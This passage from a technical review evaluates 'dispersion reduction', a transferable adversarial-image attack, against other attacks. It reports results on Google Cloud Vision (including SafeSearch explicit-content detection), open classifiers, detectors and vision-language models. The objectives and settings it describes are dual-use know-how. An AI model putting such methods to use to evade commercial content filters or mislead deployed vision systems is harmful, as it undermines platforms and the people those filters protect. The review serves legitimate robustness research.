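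The results are also unfair to the comparison attacks, because the cloud test has no run with matched settings. On the open detectors, matching the settings roughly halved dispersion reduction's average lead over DIM. The problem may be smaller for the label function, since Zhao and colleagues found that MI-FGSM reaches its full effect on other classifiers within about 10 steps and that more steps can weaken it. For objects and text, the lead over better-tuned attacks is unknown.

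These figures come from a single experiment. All 30 numbers in the table are identical in the May 2019 preprint and the CVPR paper, so the later publication isn't a replication.

### When a new label is still true

The papers' sample images give another reason to doubt the scores. With 99% confidence each time, Google labelled one picture "barn owl" before it was altered and "vertebrate" afterwards. In another picture, it located a "turtle" before the attack and an "animal" afterwards. Both new answers are correct but less specific, yet the label score counts the owl as a failure and the object score counts the turtle as missed.

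A typical cloud service returns several labels for each picture, some broad and some narrow, and more than one may be right. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) shows an unaltered photograph that Amazon's service labelled "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. The expected label, "baseball", came third. A small change in confidence could reorder such a list without making any label false.

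In the preprint's layer test, the same attack on VGG-16 reduced the accuracy of two public classifiers on ImageNet pictures, to 28.7% for Inception-v3 and 34.6% for DenseNet. Google's label function scored lower, at 23%, but it may not be easier to mislead. It can return a broad label such as "vertebrate", while the public classifiers have to choose one of 1,000 mostly narrow classes. Some of Google's changed labels are probably broad ones like this, but the papers don't report how many.

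The SafeSearch score avoids this difficulty because the images are explicit, so a rating of "unlikely" is wrong. This and the size of the gaps make the score the strongest evidence in the experiment that dispersion reduction causes errors in a commercial service on a task other than the surrogate's.

### Stricter scoring on four commercial platforms

Mao and colleagues dealt with the label problem in a much larger test of Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. For each platform, they listed the acceptable labels for each of ten ImageNet classes. An altered image counted as misclassified only if no acceptable label appeared above a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and AWS or 10% for Baidu and Aliyun. The lists could include broader terms, such as "sports" for a baseball.

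The study made 36,000 altered images by applying 180 combinations of attack and surrogate model to each of 200 pictures. It did not test dispersion reduction. Its nine attacks were all older methods, such as FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, and none of them targets a middle layer. The study tested object labels and, except on Google, the classification of faces by gender, so its results don't cover text, object boxes or explicit content.

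With ResNet surrogates, the attacks caused Google to misclassify an average of 23.2% of images, Baidu 19.3%, AWS 7.1% and Aliyun 6.4%. The researchers warn against ranking the platforms by these figures, which depend on the chosen classes, label lists and thresholds. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 25.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, a budget about 60% larger than that of Jia and colleagues.

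The 23.2% is far below the 59% of pictures whose top label changed under MI-FGSM in the 2019 test with VGG-16, despite the larger budget. Weaker attacks and surrogates explain part of the difference, since Mao and colleagues averaged over good and bad settings and trained their surrogates on only ten classes with about 500 pictures each. The stricter scoring must also matter, and it would probably lower dispersion reduction's 77% rate of changed labels.

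They also ran something close to the random-noise control that the dispersion reduction papers lack. They randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full 0.1, and redrew the pattern up to 1,000 times until it fooled the surrogate. These images misled Google 39.1% of the time, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and AWS 16.5%. On Google, they did better than images made with the surrogate's gradient. Their regression, which estimates the separate effect of each attack and platform, gives Google rates of about 31% for FGSM from a ResNet surrogate and about 24% for PGD.

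The likely reason is the total size of the change. Across their attacks, the misclassification rate had a correlation above 0.8 with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any one pixel value. A comparison that caps only the largest change, as in the 2019 test, therefore favours attacks that change every pixel value by the maximum allowed.

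### Another test of Google's label function

The 2025 version of the comparison by Zhao and colleagues helps in judging how much the size of the change matters at a budget of 16. They tested plain PGD and 23 other attacks, not including dispersion reduction, on Google's label function. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate for most of the attacks and 100 altered images for each. As in the 2019 test, an attack succeeded if it changed the top label.

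The table shows five of the results. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value, calculated from the reported image similarity (PSNR).

| Attack | Method | Top label changed | Typical change (maximum 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Raises the classification loss | 55% | 10 |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum to PGD | 61% | 15 |
| DI | Adds random resizing to PGD, without momentum | 65% | 10 |
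| FIA | Disrupts the features most important to the surrogate's answer | 74% | 12 |
| GAPF | Trains a network to produce changes that disrupt middle-layer features | 94% | 14 |

MI-FGSM made the largest changes of the five attacks, but FIA and GAPF changed more labels, so the size of the change doesn't explain this ranking. The direction of the change must matter too, and FIA and GAPF both work on the surrogate's features.

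MI-FGSM's changes to the image were close to the maximum allowed, so dispersion reduction could not have made much larger ones. If the same was true in the 2019 test, smaller changes do not explain MI-FGSM's weaker effect there. This is less certain for DIM, because neither study reports the typical size of its changes. Neither test of Google at this budget includes a random-noise control.

MI-FGSM offers the closest comparison between the two tests. It changed 59% of top labels with VGG-16 and 63% with ResNet-152 in 2019, and Zhao and colleagues measured 61% with ResNet-50. Dispersion reduction changed 77% with VGG-16 and 75% with ResNet-152 in the 2019 test, which would put it close to FIA and well behind GAPF. This placement is rough because the pictures, surrogates and versions of Google's model all differed, and each rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

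The newer test used 100 images, too few to reliably distinguish attacks with similar results. Seventeen of the 23 attacks changed between 59% and 74% of the labels, and many of the differences within that range could be due to chance. GAPF's 39-point lead over PGD is too large to be due to chance.

An earlier talk from Baidu X-Lab, where several of the preprint's researchers worked, reported a still higher success rate for a different attack on feature maps. Liu (2019), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, gave a rate above 90% on classifiers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. But that attack needed two queries to the service per image, and the talk's summary lists no result for dispersion reduction.

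### Changes to Google's models since 2019

Google updates the models behind Cloud Vision. The dates below come from the release notes and show when Google introduced a new model or made it the default.

| Function | New models since the start of May 2019 |
|---|---|
| Labels | December 2020, August 2024 |
| Objects | December 2023 |
| SafeSearch | February 2020, December 2024 |
| Texts | May 2019, May 2020, May 2022, December 2023 |

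Google changed its default text model in the month the preprint appeared, so the text-recognition figures may already have described an older model. By the CVPR conference in June 2020, Google had changed the text model again and upgraded SafeSearch, but the paper still reported the 2019 figures.

The experiment can no longer be repeated exactly, because Google typically withdraws an old model a few months after changing it. A new test would also need new outputs for the unaltered images, because the possible outputs have changed. In February 2020, for example, Google replaced labels such as "man" and "woman" with "person". If new outputs were compared with old ones, this replacement would count as a changed label even without an attack.

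Google Cloud warned in its *Service announcements* (2021) that a new text model would change the distribution of confidence scores, so a different AP in a new test might partly reflect a change in how the model ranks its boxes.

These results don't show that the newer models resist dispersion reduction. The similar results for MI-FGSM suggest that Google's label function had not become much harder to mislead by the time Zhao and colleagues tested it, at least with that attack. They didn't test the other three functions, so their results don't show whether dispersion reduction would still reduce word reading to 4.1% or explicit-content detection to 35%.

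## Re-tests on classifiers trained on other image collections

In a paper at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Zhang and colleagues tested dispersion reduction on open classifiers trained on image collections other than ImageNet. The attack damaged classifiers for broad categories, such as cats and trucks, more than plain PGD did. With three of the four surrogates, it damaged classifiers for bird species, car models and aircraft types less than PGD did. It was far weaker than PGD against other ImageNet classifiers.

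### Seven collections and four surrogates

In the cross-domain setting, the surrogate and the target both classify whole images but have different classes and training data. Zhang and colleagues used four ImageNet classifiers to make altered images: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169.

Four of the seven target collections have broad classes and small images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show objects and animals at 32 by 32 pixels, STL-10 shows them at 96 by 96, and SVHN shows digits from house numbers at 32 by 32. The other three have narrow classes and images of 448 by 448 pixels: CUB-200-2011 (200 bird species), Stanford Cars (196 car models) and FGVC Aircraft (100 aircraft types). The researchers attacked one classifier for each broad-class collection and three for each narrow-class collection, each with a different backbone.

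The re-tests used the complete test sets, which range from 3,333 aircraft images to 26,032 digit images. All the repeated-step attacks had the same step size, number of steps and budget of 10, unlike those behind the CVPR paper's published averages, which had mismatched settings. The score is the percentage of images the target still classifies correctly.

As with the detector tests, the paper doesn't specify what PGD and DIM used in place of the missing ImageNet labels, but it was presumably the surrogate's own prediction.

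### Two other ways to disturb a feature map

Two of the competing attacks also work on a middle layer without labels, but they have different objectives. Self-supervised perturbation (SSP) comes from Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*. They developed it to make training images for a network that removes perturbations, and they report the same scores for RetinaNet and SegNet as in their 2018 paper. Like the attack in that paper, SSP maximizes the distance from the original feature map:

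$$\max_{x'}\; d\big(f_k(x'),f_k(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x'_p-x_p|\le\epsilon$$

The distance d is the mean absolute difference between the two maps. They expect transfer because of an experiment with images made on Inception-v3. As they ran more repeated steps without momentum, the images fooled Inception-v4 less often and distorted the features less. With momentum, the distortion did not fall this way, and the images transferred better. This is a correlation across two attacks, so it doesn't establish that distortion causes transfer.

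Zhang and colleagues' own method, Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA), trains a generator, a network G that takes an image and outputs an altered version. Training lowers the cosine similarity between the two feature maps:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\cos\big(f_k(G_\theta(x)),f_k(x)\big),\qquad \cos(a',a)=\frac{a'\cdot a}{\lVert a'\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert}$$

Here θ is the generator's weights. The similarity is 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when the two are perpendicular. The generator trains once on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and then alters each new image in a single pass.

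The feature map (4, 1, 0, 3) shows how the three objectives differ. The last column gives the scores of class 1, with weights (1, 0, 0, 1), and rival A, with weights (0, 1, 1, 0), from the earlier linear example.

| Change to the map | New values | Standard deviation | Mean absolute distance | Cosine similarity | Class 1 / rival A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1, 0, 3) | 1.83 | 0 | 1 | 7 / 1 |
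| Halve the deviations from the mean | (3, 1.5, 1, 2.5) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 5.5 / 2.5 |
| Halve every value | (2, 0.5, 0, 1.5) | 0.91 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 / 0.5 |
| Flatten completely | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 4 / 4 |
| Add 2 to every value | (6, 3, 2, 5) | 1.83 | 2 | 0.96 | 11 / 5 |
| Mirror around the mean | (0, 3, 4, 1) | 1.83 | 3 | 0.23 | 1 / 7 |

Halving every value is as good as halving the deviations for dispersion reduction, but it gains nothing under the cosine objective, which doesn't depend on the map's overall size. Even complete flattening, the best possible result for dispersion reduction, only lowers the cosine similarity to 0.78. Mirroring the values, which makes strong features weak and weak ones strong, does best on both competing objectives and puts rival A ahead. But it leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so it gains nothing under dispersion reduction.

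Moving the feature map a large distance doesn't guarantee an error either. Adding 2 to every value moves the map further than flattening does, but class 1 still leads by 6. SSP and BIA can gain from reordering the features, whereas flattening only brings the feature values closer together.

### Broad classes and narrow classes

The table shows the average accuracy after each attack, using the basic version of BIA. Without an attack, the averages were 85.4% for the broad classes and 90.9% for the narrow ones.

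| Classes | Surrogate | PGD | DIM | Dispersion reduction | SSP | BIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | VGG-16 | 74.2 | 71.6 | 69.3 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| Broad | VGG-19 | 74.1 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Broad | ResNet-152 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 70.8 | 64.6 |
| Broad | DenseNet-169 | 76.8 | 73.0 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 66.7 |
| Narrow | VGG-16 | 84.3 | 71.5 | 86.3 | 66.5 | 51.1 |
| Narrow | VGG-19 | 84.4 | 72.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 58.7 |
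| Narrow | ResNet-152 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 83.3 | 66.5 | 47.1 |
| Narrow | DenseNet-169 | 84.1 | 68.1 | 80.8 | 48.7 | 29.2 |

On the broad classes, dispersion reduction beat PGD with all four surrogates and DIM with three. Most of its advantage came from the two CIFAR collections. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.3% to 39.0%, compared with 48.0% for PGD. With the same surrogate, it lowered the digit classifier's accuracy only from 96.0% to 93.3%, but no other attack in the table lowered it below 90%.

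On the narrow classes, dispersion reduction was weaker than PGD with VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and stronger only with DenseNet-169. With VGG-16, it did less damage than PGD to all nine target classifiers. The three car classifiers lost less than 3 points on average. The gaps between the two attacks are small, but because the test sets are large, each gap has a standard error of only about 0.4 points. The choice of pictures is therefore unlikely to explain even the smallest gap, 1.3 points with VGG-19.

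DIM beat dispersion reduction by about 13 to 18 points in these re-tests, although dispersion reduction beat it on most detectors at matched settings. SSP did more damage than dispersion reduction in all eight rows.

Zhang and colleagues also trained BIA's generator on all four surrogates at once. Compared with training on VGG-16 alone, this lowered the SENet-154 targets' accuracy from 53.0% to 29.2% on birds and from 69.9% to 46.5% on cars. On CIFAR-10, it improved the attack by only 2.4 points. Combining surrogates can considerably strengthen an attack on middle-layer features, although it barely improved dispersion reduction in the CVPR paper's detector tests.

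### ImageNet classifiers

Zhang and colleagues also attacked seven ImageNet classifiers, including the surrogate itself. The next table lists the surrogate separately from the other six because attacking it involves no transfer.

| Attack | VGG-16 itself | Other six, from VGG-16 | DenseNet-169 itself | Other six, from DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 73.9 |
| PGD | 2.5 | 45.2 | 5.0 | 39.6 |
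| DIM | 3.3 | 21.1 | 5.3 | 12.5 |
| Dispersion reduction | 21.0 | 63.4 | 24.0 | 50.4 |
| SSP | 1.0 | 32.1 | 1.3 | 16.3 |
| BIA | 1.6 | 28.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, dispersion reduction lowered the other classifiers' average accuracy by only 11 points, compared with 30 for PGD and 43 for SSP. Even VGG-19, which is closely related to the surrogate, classified 43.6% of the images correctly after dispersion reduction, compared with 4.3% after PGD.

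The attacker can see every weight of VGG-16, one of the surrogates, yet the network still classifies 21% of the images correctly after 100 steps of dispersion reduction. That is 30% of its normal accuracy. SSP reduces its accuracy to almost zero. Poor transfer is therefore not the only reason for dispersion reduction's weak results on other classifiers.

Naseer and colleagues had already found SSP strong on ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 16. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, SSP lowered Inception-v3's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 14.7% for DIM. Inception-v3's top five predictions still included the correct class for 11.0% of the images after SSP and 38.8% after DIM. Naseer and colleagues infer that label-based attacks tend to push an image into a neighbouring class, whereas SSP moves it far from its original class.

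### The layer and the strength of the re-test

Zhang and colleagues name the layers they used for BIA but not the one for dispersion reduction. With VGG-16, the omission may matter little, because BIA's pooling layer comes directly after conv3-3, although flattening a pooled map constrains only the largest value in each small area. For VGG-19 and DenseNet-169, they had no recommended layer to copy, because Lu and colleagues didn't use either network as a surrogate.

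The choice of layer can affect the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues varied BIA's layer in ResNet-152, a shallow layer worked best against classifiers of broad classes, a middle layer against classifiers of narrow classes, and a deep layer against ImageNet classifiers. If dispersion reduction behaves the same way, using a middle layer would put it at a disadvantage on ImageNet. But in Jia and colleagues' layer test, the middle layer did more damage than the deep one to both ImageNet classifiers, whichever surrogate they used.

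That earlier test also suggests that the re-test may not have run the attack at full strength. Inception-v3's accuracy was 28.7% after an attack on conv3-3 with a budget of 16, compared with 69.2% in the re-test, which used a smaller budget. The budget must account for some of this 40-point gap, but YOLOv3 gained only 9 to 16 points when the budget was halved in the CVPR supplement. The optimizers also differed, since Jia and colleagues used Adam. Running the original code at both budgets would show how much of the difference comes from the implementation.

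### Later tests

In *CDTA*, another group, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), used the original budget of 16 to attack classifiers for comic books, dishes, birds and flowers, with four network designs for each collection. They trained all 16 classifiers from scratch, so none started from ImageNet weights. Most of the comparison attacks used an ImageNet ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Dispersion reduction ran for its usual 100 steps of size 4, while MI-FGSM and DIM ran with their weaker default settings and used the surrogate's prediction in place of a label.

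The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so here a higher number means a stronger attack. Each number is an average over the four targets, with 500 random images per target and six repeats.

| Attack | Comic books | Food | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 35.2 | 44.7 | 18.3 | 16.8 |
| DIM | 38.5 | 50.7 | 22.3 | 17.5 |
| TI-DIM | 70.3 | 73.3 | 49.5 | 15.6 |
| Dispersion reduction | 45.7 | 46.9 | 16.6 | 16.5 |
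| SSP | 52.6 | 64.1 | 34.0 | 18.3 |
| CDTA | 83.8 | 94.2 | 81.6 | 27.8 |

Averaged over the four collections, dispersion reduction came eighth of nine attacks, ahead of only MI-FGSM. It beat MI-FGSM clearly on comic books and narrowly on food, but not on birds or flowers, though the difference on flowers is too small to be meaningful. With only ten steps, TI-DIM did much better than dispersion reduction on three of the collections. CDTA attacks several layers and the final output of a surrogate trained without labels.

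Li, Wu and colleagues point out that dispersion reduction and SSP were meant to attack models for other vision tasks, not classifiers trained on other image collections. Poor results on such classifiers therefore don't contradict the original results on detectors.

Li, Ma and Jiang (2025) still included dispersion reduction as a comparison in *AIM*, using VGG-16 as the surrogate, a budget of 10 and the same settings for repeated-step attacks as Zhang and colleagues. It was the weakest of six attacks in both of their tests. On narrow classes, it left accuracy at 75.3%, compared with 72.6% for PGD and 82.8% without an attack. On ten ImageNet classifiers, it left 59.1%, compared with 42.5% for PGD and 75.8% without an attack. Their own method, a generator that also receives a second image as a guide, left 40.3% and 38.8% respectively.

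The description of the narrow-class test names a flower collection, but the results list aircraft instead. Accuracy on aircraft before the attack is much lower than in the 2022 test. The ranking is the same without that collection. On birds and cars, accuracy was 83.2% after dispersion reduction and 81.5% after PGD.

Other recent papers compare their attacks with generator-based ones instead. *NAT* (2025) compares the average accuracy left by its attack on birds, cars and aircraft with the averages for GAP, CDA, BIA, LTP and FACL. It reports 50.9% for BIA, almost the same as the 51.1% that Zhang and colleagues measured with VGG-16, so the two tests are probably close enough for a rough comparison. NAT left 40.9% with one query to the target and 12.4% with 40, whereas dispersion reduction left 86.3% in the 2022 test. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision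 Transformer Features* (2025) also compares its attack with CDA and BIA on these collections.

### Why narrow classes might be harder

The smaller budget may be one reason for the weak results on narrow classes, but it can't alone explain why dispersion reduction's rank depends on the classes. A smaller budget does weaken attacks on features. When Naseer and colleagues reduced SSP's budget from 16 to 8, RetinaNet's mAP after the attack rose from 5.2 to 22.8. But dispersion reduction beat PGD on broad classes at the same budget of 10, and at a budget of 16 it still did slightly worse than MI-FGSM on birds.

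Image size could also matter, but none of these papers varied it while keeping the classes the same. If Zhang and colleagues ran the surrogate at each collection's own image size, the 40-pixel patch that determines each value at conv3-3 of VGG-16 covered an entire CIFAR image but less than a tenth of the width of a bird photograph. Flattening might then have disturbed whole objects in CIFAR but only small patches of texture in the birds. However, the attack barely affected the digits, which are as small as the CIFAR images. The results in *CDTA* also count against this explanation, because each network design had one input size for all four collections, yet the attack succeeded on 47% of the food pictures and 17% of the birds.

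Alternatively, PGD may have done better on the narrow classes because its labels were more useful there. ImageNet includes dozens of bird species, so VGG-16's prediction for a bird photograph is probably at least a similar bird, while its prediction for a 32-pixel picture may be close to arbitrary. This would fit the wider results with VGG-16 as the surrogate, where dispersion reduction was 4.8 points ahead of PGD on broad classes, 2.0 behind on narrow ones and 18.2 behind on other ImageNet classifiers, whose labels match exactly. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by giving PGD random labels.

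Neither dispersion reduction nor SSP uses labels, so labels can't explain the gap between them. Narrow classes aren't harder to disrupt in general, either. With VGG-16, SSP lowered the average for broad classes by 18 points and the average for narrow ones by 24, while dispersion reduction lowered them by 16 and 5. The most likely cause of the gap is the objective itself, unless the two attacks used very different layers.

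Flattening may fail because it can shrink the correct class's lead without changing the classifier's answer, as in the earlier linear example. This could explain why VGG-16 itself still classifies some of the images correctly, but so could an attack that ran out of budget before flattening the map very far. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring the feature map's spread and the correct class's lead before and after the attack, and none of these comparisons includes either measurement.

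## Later comparisons on detection, segmentation and newer vision models

Since the CVPR paper, researchers have seldom tested dispersion reduction on the tasks Lu and colleagues designed it for. No known study repeats the CVPR tests with the original surrogates, layers, settings and target models. *CDTA* used the original budget, step size and number of steps, but only against classifiers. Studies that ran the attack on tasks other than classification changed more of the original setup, and it usually did worse than the attacks it was compared with. Several recent studies of detection and segmentation left it out.

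### Detectors and adversarial patches

Two later papers tested dispersion reduction on detectors. Haleta and colleagues found that their own attack, DA, which increases dispersion instead, was stronger in most setups. *Cross-Task Attack* measured an average drop in mAP of only 20.6% from dispersion reduction.

*Boosting cross-task adversarial attack with random blur* (2022) keeps the classification loss and adds random erasing and Gaussian blur to an iterative attack, which makes the perturbations more varied. According to the abstract, adversarial images made this way on classifiers misled object detectors on ImageNet and VOC images. The abstract gives no scores and no comparison with dispersion reduction.

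Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) compared their attack, VRAP, with dispersion reduction in *Boosting Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Patches with Visual Relations*. They used adversarial patches, small squares that the attacker pastes over part of a picture and can fill with any pixel values. Their surrogate was a scene-graph model, which detects objects and names the relations between them, such as a car "on" a bridge. VRAP lowers the model's confidence in the correct object labels and in the most likely relations, on the theory that captioning and question answering models depend on the same relations.

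Dispersion reduction flattened the feature map after the third block of the surrogate's backbone. Each attack produced an 80 by 80 patch for use on any image, with a step size of 0.04, five iterations per epoch and at most two epochs. This differs greatly from the original attack, which computes a separate set of small changes across the whole of each image.

| Task | Score | No patch | Dispersion reduction | VRAP |
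|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, with true boxes and labels supplied | Recall | 59.6 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Relations, with true boxes supplied | Recall | 36.0 | 34.1 | 33.6 |
| Relations, from the image alone | Recall | 25.4 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Captioning | CIDEr | 146.5 | 138.2 | 138.6 |
| Captioning | SPICE | 25.5 | 24.3 | 24.2 |

Recall is the percentage of true relations that appear among the model's 20 most confident guesses. CIDEr and SPICE measure how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

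VRAP clearly beats dispersion reduction only when the scene-graph model works from the image alone. In that test, VRAP lowered the score by 3.4 points and dispersion reduction lowered it by 1.7. VRAP had an advantage there because it directly targets the outputs of that kind of model. Captioning is the better test of transfer between tasks, and the two attacks were practically tied on it. VRAP was ahead on seven of eight measures, by less than 0.4 points each, and dispersion reduction was ahead on CIDEr by 0.5. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe VRAP's transfer as significantly stronger. They didn't test a plain grey or random patch, so some of the damage from both attacks may come from covering part of the picture.

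### Vision-language models

In *VLATTACK*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test on vision-language models, which process an image and a text together. The attacker has a public pre-trained model, and the target is a copy of it that has been fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular task. Fine-tuning changes all the weights but leaves most or all of the structure intact.

Attacks that use a classification loss don't fit this setting because the two models usually have different output heads. Yin and colleagues therefore compared attacks that need only features: dispersion reduction, SSP (which pushes features away from their original values), FDA (another attack on intermediate features) and their own block-wise similarity attack (BSA). BSA lowers the cosine similarity between the original and altered features in every block of the model, including the blocks that combine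 image and text.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that changed the target's answer, so higher numbers mean stronger attacks. ViLT, BLIP, Unitab and OFA are the pre-trained models. The figures for locating an object from a description are averages over three datasets.

| Model and task | Dispersion reduction | SSP | FDA | BSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, answering questions | 23.9 | 50.4 | 29.3 | 65.2 |
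| ViLT, visual reasoning | 21.6 | 35.1 | 22.6 | 52.2 |
| BLIP, answering questions | 7.0 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 25.0 |
| BLIP, visual reasoning | 6.7 | 6.9 | 10.2 | 27.2 |
| Unitab, answering questions | 22.9 | 33.7 | 41.8 | 48.4 |
| Unitab, locating objects | 24.7 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 90.7 |
| OFA, answering questions | 25.1 | 33.9 | 40.0 | 54.1 |
| OFA, judging whether a sentence fits the image | 13.7 | 15.1 | 20.9 | 29.2 |
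| OFA, locating objects | 14.9 | 21.0 | 31.2 | 47.3 |

Dispersion reduction came last in all 13 tests. The results for locating objects are the most damaging to the original claims, because the model has to output a box, much as a detector does. On Unitab, SSP succeeded almost three times as often as dispersion reduction. Dispersion reduction was also the weakest of the four on captioning, where it lowered OFA's CIDEr score from 145.4 to 95.5, while SSP lowered it to 23.5 and BSA to 2.2.

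The setting should have helped dispersion reduction, since the attacker starts from the model that the target came from. Yin and colleagues added a classification layer to the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and fine-tuned it on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. With a ResNet-50 encoder, dispersion reduction succeeded on 71.6% of the images, compared with 85.0% for BSA. In the re-tests by Zhang and colleagues, which used an ImageNet classifier as the surrogate, dispersion reduction had barely affected a digit classifier. The shared origin is the most obvious reason it did better in Yin and colleagues' test, though the two tests differ in other ways too.

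When the encoder was a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates the patches to one another, dispersion reduction succeeded only 3.3% of the time and BSA 15.7%. All four attacks were weak here, but dispersion reduction fell much further behind BSA in relative terms. Lu and colleagues chose layers only for convolutional networks, so there is no recommended layer to flatten in a transformer, and a different layer might give a better result.

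The success rates probably overstate how often the attacks caused real mistakes. Yin and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge 650 of ViLT's answers after SSP attacks, and the workers marked 28% as definitely wrong, compared with SSP's 50% success rate on that task. The workers didn't judge answers after dispersion reduction, but its 23.9% success rate probably also includes some acceptable answers.

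### Recent segmentation attacks

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, neither test nor cite dispersion reduction. They assume that the attacker can compute the alteration on another segmentation model, the surrogate. At each step, SegTrans blanks out everything in the image except random rectangles, so that the surrogate can't, for instance, use a motorcycle to help it recognise the rider. It then raises the surrogate's loss on several of these partial images.

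Song and colleagues attacked a DeepLabv3+ model on VOC, using an FCN surrogate, a budget of 8 and 10 iterations. SegTrans reduced the model's mIoU of 75.6 by 62.6 points, compared with 51.1 for MI-FGSM, 49.9 for EBAD and 37.9 for PGD. They report that random Gaussian noise reduced mIoU by only 2.5 points. This is indirect evidence that noise alone wouldn't explain dispersion reduction's effect on segmentation either, although dispersion reduction was tested with a different budget and different models.

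*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) presents an attack on SAM3, a segmentation model that outlines every instance of whatever the user names in a short phrase. The attacker knows the model's weights and computes one perturbation for all images and phrases, with a budget of 8. The perturbation lowered average precision for the outlines from 59.4 to 18.7. The best of six comparison attacks, none of which was dispersion reduction, lowered it to 21.8.

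The SAM3 attack has one term that disturbs the features and several that target the model's confidence scores and outlines. Removing the feature term weakened the attack more than removing any other term, so attacking features is still useful on these newer models. But like SSP, that term increases the distance from the original feature map rather than flattening the map.

*Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) uses CLIP as the surrogate. Its targets are a detector and a segmentation model, both built from CLIP and with the same backbone design as the surrogate. The perturbation budget is again 8. In the CVPR supplement's tests, dispersion reduction was considerably weaker at 8 than at its usual 16.

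### How benchmarks group and compare attacks

These results come from so many different setups that they can't be used to rank the attacks. A benchmark could rank them by running every attack under the same conditions, but neither of two large recent benchmarks includes dispersion reduction.

Zhao and colleagues compared 23 attacks, which they divide into five categories:

- **Gradient stabilization** steadies the direction of the update, as MI-FGSM does with momentum.
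- **Input augmentation** transforms the image before computing the gradient, as DIM does.
- **Feature disruption** replaces the classification loss with one computed on a middle layer.
- **Surrogate refinement** changes the surrogate model itself.
- **Generative modelling** trains a network to produce the perturbation, as BIA does.

Dispersion reduction is a feature disruption attack, although Zhao and colleagues describe that category in terms of distance from the original image's features, and dispersion reduction doesn't use that distance. They tested five feature attacks. TAP and ILA push features away from the original image's, AA pulls them towards another image's, and FIA and NAA concentrate on the features that matter most to the surrogate model's prediction.

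They recommend that researchers give attacks in the same category the same settings, plot success against the number of steps, and measure visibility in several ways instead of only capping the largest change to a pixel value. By their count, only about half of earlier comparisons of transferability were fair. For example, the paper that introduced image shifting (TI) did not compare it directly with the earlier random resizing method (DI), which was consistently better. Several newer attacks averaged gradients over many copies of an image but were compared with older ones that used a single copy. With equal numbers of copies, DI beat all the later methods of its kind.

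The rule on visibility came from their finding that almost all the transfer attacks changed images more noticeably than PGD, even with the same cap. In *SegTrans*, for example, the reported PSNR values imply that a typical pixel value changed by about 7.5 out of a possible 8 under SegTrans, 6.2 under MI-FGSM and 3.3 under EBAD and PGD. Some of SegTrans's lead over EBAD may therefore come from making larger changes.

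Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 attacks in six categories. They tested 17 attacks with modified objectives, most of them feature-based, but did not test dispersion reduction. They made the adversarial images on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 and 10 steps of size 1.6, then tested them on other classifiers and on defences.

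They also say researchers should report how much computation an attack requires and save altered images in an ordinary format before testing them, because rounding to whole pixel values can weaken an attack. They warn against comparing attacks from different categories, because an attacker can often combine them.

### Features that matter to a class

Many recent feature attacks, including FIA and NAA, weight each feature by its importance to the image's class. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, describe the usual procedure. The attacker makes several distorted copies of the image, for example by masking random pixels. For each copy, they compute how the surrogate's output for the correct class responds to each value in a middle layer. Averaging these gradients removes some of the quirks of any one copy and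 gives a weight Δ_i for each feature. The attack then lowers

$$L(x')=\sum_i \Delta_i\,f_{k,i}(x')$$

where f_{k,i} is feature i at layer k. If Δ_i is the gradient of the correct class's score, lowering L suppresses the features that support that class and strengthens those that count against it. Luo and colleagues calculate the weights after mixing in blocks from other pictures and disturbing the image's frequencies, so that they reflect both the objects and their textures.

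The feature map (4, 1, 0, 3) illustrates the tradeoff in weighting features by importance. Class 1 has weights (1, 0, 0, 1), so an importance-weighted attack lowers only the first and last features. Moving the map a distance of 1.58 this way gives about (2.9, 1, 0, 1.9) and lowers the class's score from 7 to 4.8. Dispersion reduction moves the map the same distance when it halves the deviations from the mean, but it lowers the score only to 5.5. If a text reader relies on the second and third features, the importance-weighted attack doesn't affect its output, because both features stay the same. Dispersion reduction changes them to 1.5 and 1, which might disrupt the reader.

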